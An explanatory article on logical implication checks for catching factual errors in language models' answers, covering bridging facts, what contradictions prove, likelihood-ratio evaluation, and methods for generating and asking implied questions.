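# Logical implication checks for errors in language models' factual answers

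## What an implication check is and what a contradiction shows

An implication check is a method for finding factual errors in the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Someone takes a statement the model has made, works out what else must be true if the statement is true, and asks the model about that. If the reply contradicts the statement, at least one of the two is wrong, and the person can tell this without knowing the right answer.

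*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) includes a false claim by OpenAI's GPT-3 that Louis Oosthuizen, the golfer who won the 2010 Open Championship, is American because he was born in the United States. He is a South African from Mossel Bay. The researchers had asked GPT-3 for a wrong answer because they wanted a set of claims that a good check should always reject. One way to check this claim is to ask the model whether an American won the 2010 Open Championship. If Oosthuizen is American and won that tournament, the answer must be yes. If the model replies that no American won it that year, its answers cannot all be true, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about Oosthuizen.

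The *claim* is the factual statement being tested, here that Oosthuizen is American. The question about an American winner is an *implied question*, which has only one possible answer if the claim is true. The *bridging fact* links the claim to that answer, here that Oosthuizen won the 2010 Open. A *conflict* is a set of the model's answers that cannot all be true together. Cohen and colleagues call the model that generates the questions the *examiner* and the model whose claim is being tested the *examinee*. One model can fill both roles, with a different prompt for each.

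Bridging facts are easy to overlook. Oosthuizen's nationality does not settle where he was born, because that inference needs the bridging fact that Americans are born in America, and many are not. GPT-3 did give his birthplace as its reason, so asking where he was born would test that reason, but people often give bad reasons for true conclusions. *Cross-Examiner* (2025), which draws follow-up questions from models' explanations of their answers, gives an illustration in which a model replies that a woman likes to swim and is therefore a fish. The error is in the bridging fact that anyone who likes to swim is a fish.

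The model also has to affirm the bridging fact. If the examiner merely assumes that Oosthuizen won in 2010, and the model would have named somebody else, then the model can call him American and deny that an American won without contradicting itself. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) makes the same point with three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. These conflict only when all three are taken together, so a check that compared answers two at a time would miss the contradiction.

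An implied question is a different question from the original. Sampling several answers to the same question and counting how many agree is a common way to spot guesses, but it measures how often the model repeats an answer, and a model can repeat a wrong one. Paraphrasing the question is closer to an implication check. "What is Oosthuizen's nationality?" and "Which country is Oosthuizen from?" should get the same answer, and a mismatch would also be a conflict. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) treat this sort of test, where the answer should stay the same when the wording changes, as the simplest member of a larger family. They found errors this way in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% when they rotated or mirrored the board in positions where that makes no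 difference to the game.

Still, a paraphrase asks for the same fact in other words, while the question about the 2010 Open asks for a different fact, which the model may have learned from different texts. Cohen and colleagues' examiners used both kinds of question. The researchers read a sample of 96 examinations by hand and found a paraphrase of the original question in about 60% of them, so their results do not isolate the effect of implied questions.

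Looking the answer up compares the claim with an outside source. If the source is reliable, this can show that the claim itself is false, which questioning the model cannot do.

### What a conflict shows

If a claim C and a bridging fact B are both true, then the implied answer Q is true. The model affirms C and B but denies Q. Each of its three answers may be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations, and the implication rules out only the one where all three are right. The claim is true in three of the remaining seven.

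In the Oosthuizen case the error is in C, but it can also be elsewhere. A model might correctly answer that Oosthuizen is South African and that he won the 2010 Open, then deny that a South African won it. In that case the claim is right and the last answer is wrong. Or a model might correctly answer that he is South African but wrongly answer that he won the 2012 Masters, where he came second. If it then denies that a South African won that tournament, the denial is correct and the error is in the bridging fact.

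The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem at the start of the twentieth century. He argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it requires other assumptions. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's mechanics, and general relativity corrected it.

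A contradiction shows that at least one of the claims involved is false, but not which one. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation*, Socrates led people to contradict themselves and often took this to justify rejecting their original thesis, which does not follow. An implication check that rejects every claim involved in a conflict makes the same inference, which may be a good guess but is not proven by the contradiction.

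More than one answer may be wrong. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) examined pairs of contradictory sentences from ChatGPT, and its annotators judged both sentences false in 63.1% of the pairs. This figure comes from one early model and covers pairs of sentences rather than chains with a bridging fact, but it suggests that replacing the first answer with the second is a poor way to resolve a conflict.

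### What agreement shows

If the model answers that an American did win the 2010 Open, that does not prove C, because inferring C from Q would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A false claim can pass the check in two different ways.

A false claim can pass an implication check in two ways. First, the consequence being tested may be true. The claim that Oosthuizen is American and won the 2010 Open is false, but it implies that somebody from outside Europe won, which is true. A model with accurate information about the tournament would affirm this consequence, so the question could not expose the error. Second, the model may also be wrong about the consequence, in a way that fits the false claim. It may affirm that Oosthuizen is American, that an American won at St Andrews in 2010, and perhaps that Oosthuizen grew up in Florida. This is a *coherent error*, a false claim whose tested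 consequences the model also affirms. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) raises the general objection that many factual errors produce no internal contradiction.

A model can also avoid contradictions by not committing to a claim. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) counts each broken if-then rule as an error and notes that a system can lower its error count by not affirming the "if" part. A language model could do this by hedging on the bridging fact or answering that it does not know who won.

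A single conflict proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one, but no number of agreements rules out that another question would expose an error. Fluri and colleagues make the same point about whole models. One counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, while proving that a model is consistent is hard for most properties.

### From a conflict to a verdict on the claim

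A contradiction can still be evidence against the claim in particular. This is the case if the model's answers contradict the claim's implications more often when the claim is false than when it is true, even though contradictions can have other causes. If contradictions are equally common in both cases, they provide no evidence about whether the claim is true.

Cohen and colleagues assume that inconsistencies are more likely to occur with incorrect claims, and Fluri and colleagues mention a similar assumption, that consistent answers come more easily to someone telling the truth. One possible reason is that reports that mention a champion's nationality tend to mention related facts too, so a model trained on them has had many chances to learn answers that fit together, while a wrong answer improvised for one question was not learned alongside related facts. This reasoning does not cover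 popular misconceptions, because their consequences are repeated along with them. How much more often incorrect claims lead to inconsistencies, and for which kinds of claims, has to be measured.

The measurements require a set of claims independently established as true or false, and a record of whether the check accepts or rejects each one. Medicine has long used the same quantities to judge diagnostic tests, and *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) reviews them under their medical names.

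| Measure | Definition | Medical name |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all tested claims that are false | Prevalence |
| Recall | Share of false claims that the check rejects | Sensitivity |
| False-alarm rate | Share of true claims that the check rejects | One minus specificity |
| Precision | Share of rejected claims that are in fact false | Positive predictive value |
| Likelihood ratio | Recall divided by false-alarm rate | Positive likelihood ratio |

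Recall by itself is nearly worthless as a recommendation. A check that rejected everything would have a recall of 100%, and its false-alarm rate would be 100% as well, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Precision answers the question a user actually has (the check has rejected this claim, so how likely is it to be false?), but it depends on the mix of claims as well as on the check. Bayes' rule separates the two influences. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

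odds that a rejected claim is false = likelihood ratio × odds that a claim is false before the check

or, in terms of the measures in the table:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (recall ÷ false-alarm rate) × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate))

A verdict with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds that a claim is false. If the ratio is above 1, a rejection makes falsehood more likely, but how likely depends heavily on what share of the claims were false to begin with. Cohen and colleagues found that about 19% of ChatGPT's claims were false on LAMA, a collection of simple facts, and about 54% on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. If a check had a likelihood ratio of 5 on both (a figure chosen for illustration), its precision would be about 54% on LAMA and 86% on PopQA.

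The likelihood ratio may also change from one set of claims to the next. In theory it depends only on the test, but Habibzadeh reports that an umbrella review covering 416 studies of medical tests found that specificity tended to fall as the disease became more common in the people studied. This means that a larger share of healthy people tested positive. Similarly, a likelihood ratio measured on trivia questions may not hold for questions about drug doses.

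An acceptance also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of false claims that the check accepts divided by the share of true claims that it accepts. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a blood-sugar test for diabetes with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A positive result multiplies the odds of diabetes by 12, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.42. If an implication check had the same rates, a rejection would be strong evidence that a claim is false, but an acceptance would be only weak evidence that it is true.

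### Where the idea comes from and why it appeals

Cohen and colleagues based their method on courtroom cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions a witness to try to draw out a contradiction. They quote the line "Were you lying then or are you lying now?" from the 1957 film *Witness for the Prosecution*. The comparison is a little misleading, because a lying witness knows the truth and hides it, while a language model can contradict itself without intending to deceive. The model may be more like the people Socrates questioned, who were sincere but confused.

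Implication checks descend more directly from consistency tests for question-answering systems. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, argued that a system which answers "red" when asked the colour of a rose should lose marks if it then denies that the rose is red. They drew their implied questions only from answers the system had got right, so the first answer was true in every conflict they counted. The systems still contradicted themselves often. The aim was to grade systems, so it did not matter which of the two answers was wrong. Using a conflict to decide whether a particular claim is false also requires knowing which answer is wrong.

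The check needs no reference answer, which helps when a search can't settle a claim. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* reports that relevant online text could neither confirm nor refute 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions. The check also needs no access to the model's internals. For ChatGPT, Cohen and colleagues could not compare their method, cross-examination, with one that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, because OpenAI's interface did not supply them. Cross-examination only required asking the model questions, although it took several for each claim, and each one costs money.

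Fluri and colleagues propose a more ambitious use, which is to check answers to questions that nobody can answer yet. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and we can tell this before the tournament starts.

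## Writing questions whose answers follow from the claim

An implied question asks about something that follows from the model's claim, as getting through the group stage follows from winning the World Cup. The claim must determine the answer. The question must also be able to expose an error, which it can't do if the model would give the same answer whether the claim was true or false.

### Kinds of implication

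The closest link is *equivalence*. If a model answers that a man painted the wall, it must answer yes to "Did the man paint the wall?", since both answers state the same fact. Negation belongs here too, because anyone who affirms a statement must deny its negation. So does contraposition, which turns "all birds can fly" into "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use this pair in *LGMT* to explain how they test models' reasoning. The two sentences are equivalent even though both are false, since penguins are birds that cannot fly.

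A *necessary condition* must hold if the claim is true, but it may also hold if the claim is false. If a picture contains exactly one bird, it contains at least one, but a picture with at least one bird may contain several. *Mutual exclusion* means that two claims cannot both be true. If a room is a bathroom, it is not a kitchen, so a model that answers yes to both has given contradictory answers.

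Some questions reverse the relation in the claim. Marriage is *symmetric*, so if Ann is married to Bob, Bob is married to Ann. Motherhood is not symmetric, but it has an *inverse*, so if Ann is Bob's mother, Bob is Ann's child. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined GPTKB, a database of facts drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and found that "founder" and "author" were wrongly listed as symmetric. This happened because a clustering step had merged "founder" with "founder of". A rule based on that error would turn the claim that Steve Jobs founded Apple into a question about whether Apple founded Steve Jobs.

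*Transitive* relations form chains. A Golden Retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, so a Golden Retriever is a mammal. If the claim is that a Golden Retriever is a dog, the bridging fact is that every dog is a mammal. Many relations don't chain this way. For example, a team that beat the team that beat Brazil has not necessarily beaten Brazil.

Other bridging facts, such as Oosthuizen's win in the 2010 Open, are unrelated to chains. A link that looks direct can also depend on an unstated bridging fact. For example, being American rules out being South African only for someone with a single nationality. Similarly, a sofa can be both blue and orange.

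The golden retriever example comes from *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), a study of logical consistency that gives each type of constraint an "informativeness" value. Transitivity scores 0.193 and mutual exclusion scores 1.0. These values match what you get by counting the combinations of answers each constraint forbids. Transitivity across three statements forbids one of eight combinations, and log₂(8/7) is about 0.193. The formula for mutual exclusion requires exactly one of two statements to be true, which forbids two of four combinations, and log₂(4/2) is 1.

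That formula is stricter than ordinary mutual exclusion, which forbids only a yes to both questions. A model that called the Golden Retriever a bird would answer no when asked whether it is a mammal and no when asked whether it is a reptile. Those answers break the formula but don't contradict each other. Ordinary exclusion rules out one of the four combinations of answers, so its value is about 0.415. The count treats all combinations as equally likely, so it can't be used to predict which questions will expose a model's errors.

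### Rules for turning an answer into a question

Ribeiro and colleagues built a rule-based generator that derives implied questions from human-written questions in two datasets, VQA and SQuAD. VQA has questions about pictures, and SQuAD has questions about paragraphs of text, with every answer a stretch of words from the paragraph. GQA, a dataset from the same year, did something similar for computer-written questions.

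Given the VQA question "What room is this?" and the answer "bathroom", the generator combines the two into the statement "This is a bathroom" using a parser, a program that finds the subject, verb and object of a sentence. The generator then moves the verb to the front to get "Is this a bathroom?", with the expected answer yes. Other rules produce necessary conditions. If the answer is a noun, the generator writes a question about whether that thing is in the picture, and if the answer is a number, it writes one about whether there are any. For mutual exclusion, it looks the answer up in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and picks an antonym or another member of the same category, such as "kitchen". A simple statistical language model then smooths the wording by adding words like "the" and "a".

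Yes-or-no questions don't suit SQuAD, because the answer has to appear in the paragraph. The generator instead asks for a different part of the statement. "When did Zhenjin die?" with the answer "1285" becomes "Who died in 1285?", and "Who received a bid in 1915?" with the answer "Edison" becomes "When did Edison receive a bid?"

The rules yielded at least one implied question for 67.3% of the original questions in VQA and 73.2% of those in SQuAD. In VQA, equivalence covered 56.8% of these questions, necessary conditions 50.2% and mutual exclusion 34.6%. Five crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks, rated each of 100 generated questions per collection on grammar, naturalness and correctness. The average scores were almost the same as for the original questions.

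A question may be well written and correctly answered even if its answer doesn't follow from the claim, so the researchers tested validity separately. They hid the picture or paragraph and showed workers only the original question and answer. The workers had to answer the implied question assuming the original answer was right, or abstain if they couldn't tell. The researchers also mixed in control questions about the same picture or paragraph, whose answers did not follow from the original answer. A worker told that there are four zebras should be able to say whether there are any zebras, but not whether the scene is in the wild.

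Workers answered 99% of the implied questions about pictures and 13% of the controls. For paragraphs, they answered 95% and 4%. In both collections, 97% of their answers to implied questions were right. Their answers to controls were right 77% of the time for pictures and 50% for paragraphs, but they answered only about 13 controls for pictures and four for paragraphs. Without the controls, good guessing could explain a high score on the implied questions.

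Ribeiro and colleagues asked seven question-answering systems the implied questions, counting only cases where the system had answered the original question correctly. The table shows the percentage of implied questions answered consistently by each of the three systems that answer questions about pictures.

| System | Equivalence | Mutual exclusion | Necessary condition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
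| SAAA | 76.6 | 42.3 | 90.2 | 72.7 |
| Count | 81.2 | 42.8 | 92.0 | 75.0 |
| BAN | 73.1 | 50.4 | 87.3 | 72.5 |

Mutual exclusion was the worst category for all three systems, which scored at or below the 50% expected by chance. They did especially poorly on questions about number, such as whether there were two birds after a system had correctly counted one. They answered these consistently only 22.4% to 35.3% of the time, and Count, which has a component built for counting, scored lowest. The researchers suspect that the systems learned to produce numbers but not to handle them in questions, because numbers appear in 12.3% of the training answers but only 0.3% of the training questions.

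The four paragraph systems had average consistency scores between 70.9% and 72.9%, even though any overlap with the implied answer counted as consistent. They did worst when the question asked for the direct object of the sentence.

Each of these systems had learned to answer questions about a picture or paragraph supplied with the question. None was a large language model like ChatGPT, so the scores don't indicate how often a current model contradicts itself.

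In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added generated implications to the training data, and the picture systems' consistency on new rule-written questions rose to between 94.1% and 95.0%. The same systems improved by only 2.6 to 5.6 percentage points on implications written by crowd workers. Many of these used patterns that the rules lacked, such as negations, comparatives and common sense (a double-decker bus has two levels). A model trained on a template may pass every question written from it and still be inconsistent elsewhere.

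The SQuAD rules also need changing before anyone can use them on claims made from memory. "Who died in 1285?" has one answer in a paragraph about Kublai Khan's heir, but many people died that year. Without the paragraph, a model could name another of them and still be consistent.

### Deriving questions from a knowledge base

*Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a database instead of a model's answer. The system collects facts from Wikipedia and its structured companion Wikidata, and stores them as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). The collection has about 1.6 million triples on 54,483 people, places and other entities.

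A program written in Prolog, a language for logical inference, then derives new facts from the stored ones. It has rules for negation, symmetric relations, inverse relations and transitive chains, and a fifth kind that combines the others. For example, if two people both fought in the First World War, the program can derive that they took part in the same war. Templates turn each derived fact into a question beginning "Is it true that...", whose answer is yes, and sometimes also into an opposite question whose answer is no.

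The model under test may answer yes, no or "I don't know", and must list the facts behind its answer. Software converts that list into triples and compares them with the database. If the similarity of either the entities or the relations is below 0.8, the reply counts as a hallucination. An "I don't know" counts as a normal response.

Checking only a model's yes-or-no answer can miss errors in the reasons it gives. The researchers asked Llama 2, a model from Meta, whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. It correctly answered yes, but it placed Karbyshev, who died in 1945, in the Chechen Wars, gave his year of birth as 1960, and concluded that he was alive during the Second World War.

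On 7,200 questions, the hallucination rates of six models ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the worst, with ChatGPT at 42.1%. Transitive chains triggered the most hallucinations. GPT-4, used as a classifier, attributed about half of the hallucinations to faulty inference rather than false facts. The researchers reviewed 100 of its labels and found about 71% correct, so the split is rough. Still, it suggests that a hard implied question tests a model's reasoning as well as its knowledge.

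Li and colleagues estimate that their hallucination labels are 99.6% accurate. They examined 270 replies while choosing the 0.8 threshold and found all of them correctly classified, then applied Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that an unbroken run continues (271 ÷ 272). The result is less impressive than it sounds because the same replies helped to set the threshold, so they were not an independent test.

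These hallucination rates measure disagreement with a database. They don't show how often a model contradicts itself, because nobody asked the models for a claim first. The examiner could turn the method into an implication check by replacing the starting fact with the model's own claim. If the model claimed (Oosthuizen, nationality, American), the rules would combine that with (2010 Open, winner, Oosthuizen) to derive that an American won the 2010 Open. The second triple can come from the database, but the examiner still has to ask the model whether that triple is true.

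*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) describes a later version of the system that adds rules about time, and tests nine models. These rules can turn dates into questions. For example, a claim that someone won a tournament in a given year implies that they were born before then. The main limitation of both versions is that they can only generate questions about relations that someone has put in the database and written a rule for.

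### Having a model write the questions

A language model can write a question about almost any claim. Cohen and colleagues told GPT-3, acting as the examiner, that it could ask any question to prove the claim wrong, and it produced a mixture of paraphrases, implied questions and requests for evidence. But nothing guarantees that a question follows from the claim, or that the examiner has worked out the right answer to expect.

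*Cross-Examiner* tries to combine this flexibility with some of the discipline of rules. It takes a multiple-choice question, a model's answer and the model's explanation, and extracts one set of triples from the question and another from the explanation. It then looks for patterns that might make a good follow-up question. The preferred pattern is a *path*, in which the object of one triple is the subject of another. If the question mentions that a guest at a charity dinner was donating items, and the explanation treats donating items as giving, the two triples form a path. A language model turns them into a yes-or-no question asking whether the guest donating items implies that they were giving. The expected answer, which is yes in this case, comes from the pattern and any negation in it.

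If there is no path, the system looks for two triples about the same answer option. If it finds none, it looks for a single triple to turn into a question. The expected answers are sometimes wrong. In the same charity example, the system also generates "Is donating items giving?" and expects the answer no. Both questions came from a muddled explanation, in which the model reasoned that one guest was giving and then chose the other.

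To compare the system with simpler methods, the researchers took 20 questions from BBQ, a dataset for detecting social bias, and collected answers and explanations from Google's Flan-UL2 model. Three people reviewed each follow-up question. To earn full marks, it had to be a coherent yes-or-no question that could reveal a contradiction, and its expected answer had to be correct. The best version used Llama 3 to extract the triples and write two questions for each explanation. Of its 40 attempts, 45% earned full marks, 30% failed to produce a usable question and answer, and 25% produced a poor one.

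The comparison method, from 2023, has a language model write the questions and expected answers unaided. It also did best with Llama 3, earning full marks on 38.3% of 60 attempts and failing on only 6.7%. But 45.0% of its attempts were coherent yes-or-no questions that could not reveal a contradiction.

Failing to produce a question matters less than producing a poor one, because software can detect the failure and discard it. Excluding these failures, about 64% of the questions from the best version of *Cross-Examiner* received full marks, compared with 41% of those from the unaided model. The gap may be partly luck, because the researchers picked the best of 18 versions of their own system and the best of nine versions of the other, using the same 20 explanations. *Cross-Examiner* also did better on average across all versions, with full marks on about 31% of attempts, compared with 20%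 for the unaided model.

Asking for more questions lowered the share with full marks, from 37.5% when the system wrote one question for each explanation to 21.7% when it wrote three. This is probably because short explanations don't contain three things worth asking about. The comparison used only models from 2024 or earlier and explanations about social situations, so it doesn't show how well a current model would write implied questions about facts.

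### Valid questions that test nothing

Almost half of the unaided model's attempts could not have revealed a contradiction. A question can have this flaw even if its answer follows from the claim. Cohen and colleagues describe a model that claimed the Greek god of marriage was Hera, when the expected answer was Hymenaeus. The examiner asked whether Hera was associated with marriage in any way. The model answered yes, as the claim implied, and this was correct because Hera is the goddess of marriage, so the question could not expose the error.

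The table lists four questions implied by the claim that Oosthuizen is American. It ranks them by how much a well-informed model's answer should depend on whether the claim is true.

| Rank | Question | Answer if the claim is true | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did a South African win the 2010 Open? | No | Yes |
| 2 | Has he played for the International Team in the Presidents Cup? | No | Yes |
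| 3 | Did someone from outside Europe win the 2010 Open? | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Is he a professional golfer? | Yes | Yes |

The answer to "Is he a professional golfer?" follows from his winning the Open, because no amateur has won it since Bobby Jones in 1930. But the question doesn't test his nationality, since his profession has no bearing on it. The question about Europe would expose the error if he were Spanish, but not if he is South African. In the Presidents Cup, the United States plays the rest of the world outside Europe, so an American could not play for the International Team. Asking whether he played for that team would work in principle, but a model is less likely to know who played in the Presidents Cup than who won the Open. Asking whether a South African won the Open distinguishes the two cases, as long as he has only one nationality and the model agrees that he won.

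A weakness of the top question is that someone had to think of South Africa. If Oosthuizen had been Australian, the correct answer would have been no, just as it would be if he were American. An examiner who doesn't know the winner's nationality should ask whether an American won, or which country the winner came from. If the claim is false, the correct answer to either question contradicts it, whatever his real nationality.

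A little algebra shows what makes a question informative. Let *d* be the share of false claims for which the consequence is false as well. Let *k* be the chance that the model correctly denies a false consequence, and *e* the chance that it wrongly denies a true one. Assume that *e* is the same for true and false claims and that the model accepts any bridging facts. If the claim is true, only a mistake can cause a conflict, so the false-alarm rate is *e*. If the claim is false, a conflict occurs with probability *dk* + (1 − *d*)*e*. Dividing the second by the first gives

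likelihood ratio = 1 + d × (k ÷ e − 1)

Suppose that *k* is 50% and *e* is 5%. For the question about his profession, *d* is zero, so the ratio is 1 and a conflict provides no evidence against the claim. For the question about Europe, *d* is the share of golfers wrongly called American who are European. If that share is 20%, the ratio is 2.8. For the question of whether an American won, *d* is 100% and the ratio is 10.

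The formula also shows why the examiner should ask about things the model is likely to know. If *k* is no higher than *e*, the model's denials are unrelated to the truth, and even a perfectly chosen consequence gives a ratio of 1 or less. A model that knows a fact in one direction may not know it in the other. In the GPTKB audit, *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, the model supplied the missing half of a symmetric pair only 9% of the time.

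### Plausible consequences that do not follow

The answer to "Was he born in the United States?" does not follow from the claim, but the question may still be worth asking. Suppose that 10% of the golfers correctly called American were born abroad, and that none of those wrongly called American were born in the United States. With *k* and *e* as before, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.5%, because the model will sometimes correctly report a foreign birthplace. The likelihood ratio is then about 5.3, compared with 10 for asking whether an American won and 2.8 for the question about Europe, whose answer does follow from the claim.

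If the answer to a question doesn't follow from the model's claim, an unexpected answer doesn't prove an error. For example, a model may be right both that someone is American and that they were born in Canada. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar requirement in metamorphic testing, which looks for software faults by comparing a program's outputs for related inputs. The relation between the outputs has to be a *necessary* property of a correct program, or breaking it does not reveal a fault. The paper notes that finding good relations by hand takes a lot of work and expertise, which has held the method back.

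A small change of wording can turn a valid implication into an invalid one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model accepted that "My car has four wheels" implies "I own a car". When they replaced "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the model answered that the conclusion was unknown. This was correct, since the vehicle might be a quad bike, but anyone who treated the two words as interchangeable when writing the test would have counted it as an error.

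They write the statement in logical notation, apply a law that preserves its meaning, such as contraposition, and then translate the result into English. The translation is the main source of error, so they check a sample of the results for translation mistakes. The approach works for equivalences, but it can't determine whether all Americans were born in America, because that depends on facts about the world.

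The validity test of Ribeiro and colleagues is more useful for bridging facts of that sort. Someone who sees only the claim and the stated bridging facts tries to answer the implied question, and abstains if the answer doesn't follow. Control questions show whether that person is guessing. However, people may fill gaps with whatever seems likely. Many people told that a golfer is American would assume, without noticing, that he was born in the United States. A stricter instruction would be to look for a possible case where the claim is true but the expected answer is wrong. A single American golfer born abroad is enough to reject the birthplace question.

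A language model can do some of this screening. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* used one to filter automatically generated test items for correctness and naturalness, leaving roughly 500 to 1,000 for each type of constraint. But a model that wrote an invalid question because it treats all Americans as born in America will probably approve the question for the same reason, so a different model or a person should do the screening.

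Some faults are easy to spot. One of the rule-written questions that Ribeiro and colleagues published reads "Is the area on the top of the clock tower?", because the generator used "area" as the alternative to the correct answer, a cross. Other faults require judgement. The reviewers in *Cross-Examiner* had an agreement score of 0.649, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though they had detailed written criteria.

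These screens don't remove questions that are valid but useless. To find those, the examiner can answer each question twice, once assuming that Oosthuizen is American and once assuming that he is South African. The answer to "Is he a professional golfer?" is yes both times, so the question can't help check his nationality.

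## Asking the questions and reaching a verdict

An examiner with a valid implied question still has to decide how to ask it. It can show the model its original claim or hide it, ask for a yes-or-no answer or a full sentence, and ask once or several times. These choices affect how often the answers conflict, for both false and true claims. The examiner then needs a way to recognise conflicts and a rule for turning them into a verdict.

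### Showing or hiding the claim

Cohen and colleagues ran each examination as one conversation, so the examinee model's context included its claim and its earlier answers. The questions came with an instruction to answer them "regarding your claim". The alternative is to ask each question in a new session, where the model has no access to what it said before.

One reason to ask each question in a fresh session is that a model may adjust its answers to fit a claim it can see. If it has just called Oosthuizen American, it may say that an American won the 2010 Open because that fits, and the false claim passes the check. In a fresh session, the answer depends only on what the model has learned about the tournament. But every question then has to make sense by itself. "Which country did he represent?" is unclear without the earlier conversation. If a model interprets two questions in different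 ways, its answers can also conflict even if both are correct.

Earlier answers influence later ones. In *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), the researchers asked Macaw, a question-answering model, thousands of yes-or-no questions about animals and plants. Macaw said that a swallow has gills, but changed its answer when first reminded of its own answer that a swallow is not a fish. It correctly said that a poodle is a dog, but denied this after being shown its own wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal.

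The researchers then systematically added three of Macaw's earlier answers to each new question as reminders. When they chose the answers most likely to clash with a wrong reply, Macaw's answers were consistent with 81.0% of the applicable rules (such as "if it is a dog, it has a tail"), compared with 72.5% without reminders. With random reminders about the same animal or plant, the figure was 72.3%. Both kinds of reminder made the answers more accurate.

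So a model that sees a relevant earlier answer tends to agree with it. That's useful for someone who wants better answers, but it removes the conflicts that an implication check relies on. The experiment measured accuracy and consistency, not how many false claims a check would catch, so it doesn't show which protocol is better. A model can also still contradict a claim it sees, which exposes the error. In the example about the Greek god of marriage, the examinee could see its claim that the answer was Hera but still answered Hymenaeus when the examiner asked the question again.

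Asking questions separately does produce conflicting answers from a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, Song, Son and Lee (2025) gave it groups of related cause-and-effect questions, asking each question independently, and got inconsistent answers in 48.9% of the groups.

### Fixed questions and follow-ups

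Someone can check every question on a fixed list for validity in advance, write down the expected answers, and put the same list to several models. Follow-up questions let the examiner use the model's earlier answers. If the model answers that Oosthuizen grew up in Mossel Bay, the examiner can ask which country that is in. The reply "South Africa" doesn't contradict the claim, since an American can grow up there, but it gives the examiner a reason to ask whether a South African won the 2010 Open.

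The examiners in Cohen and colleagues' study could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. In the Hera example, the examiner asked more about the role of Hymenaeus, whose name had come up in the first round. Improvised questions are risky because nobody has checked whether they follow from the claim.

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that a second round of questions helps. Their system asks GPT-3 for reasons why a statement is true and reasons why it is false. If GPT-3 gives unstable answers about one of those reasons, the system asks for reasons for and against that reason too. On Com2Sense, a collection of true-or-false statements about everyday life, the system was 61.3% accurate with one round, 72.5% with two and 72.4% with three. The researchers think longer chains drift off topic. They measured whether the final answer was right,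 so the gain may be a different size when the goal is to catch false claims.

### Yes-or-no and open answers

Software can score the answer to a yes-or-no question by comparing one word with the expected answer, but some models answer yes to almost anything. Macaw, for example, affirmed that a poodle is a bathroom. It affirmed about 98% of the true statements in the BeliefBank tests, but only about 54% of the statements it affirmed were true.

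Suppose a model like this has called Oosthuizen American. It will probably say yes when asked whether an American won the 2010 Open, so the false claim passes. It will probably also say yes when asked whether a South African won. That answer contradicts the claim, but it is not evidence of an error, because the model would have said yes even if the winner had been American.

One remedy is to ask the model about both a statement and its negation. Jung and colleagues call a statement "logically integral" if the model affirms one and denies the other, and their system relies only on reasons that pass this test. GPT-3 can be surprisingly inconsistent. It accepted both that the number one comes before zero and that it comes after zero.

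A model can't answer an open question just by agreeing. Kassner and colleagues report an exchange in which a model said that oxygen is colourless, but answered "blue" when asked what colour it is. It also said that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green. The yes-or-no question alone would have made the model look well informed. But open answers are harder to compare, and the example doesn't show which format catches more false claims for a given number of false alarms.

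### Repeated answers and reasoning

A single answer may be a fluke, so an examiner can ask the same implied question several times and use the majority answer, which removes some flukes. If it instead counts a conflict whenever any answer disagrees with the claim, it will count more flukes as conflicts.

Jung and colleagues varied the number of explanations their system sampled for each side of a statement. Accuracy on Com2Sense rose from 62.4% with one explanation to 72.5% with three, then levelled off and was 72.1% with ten. They suggest that additional explanations mostly repeat earlier ones.

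They also compared the system with self-consistency, a method that has the model reason through the same question repeatedly and takes the majority answer. Self-consistency was 61.4% accurate with 20 samples, while the maieutic system was 72.5% accurate with at most 18 explanations per statement. This supports asking about related facts over repeating a question, although the maieutic system also used a separate model to compare the explanations.

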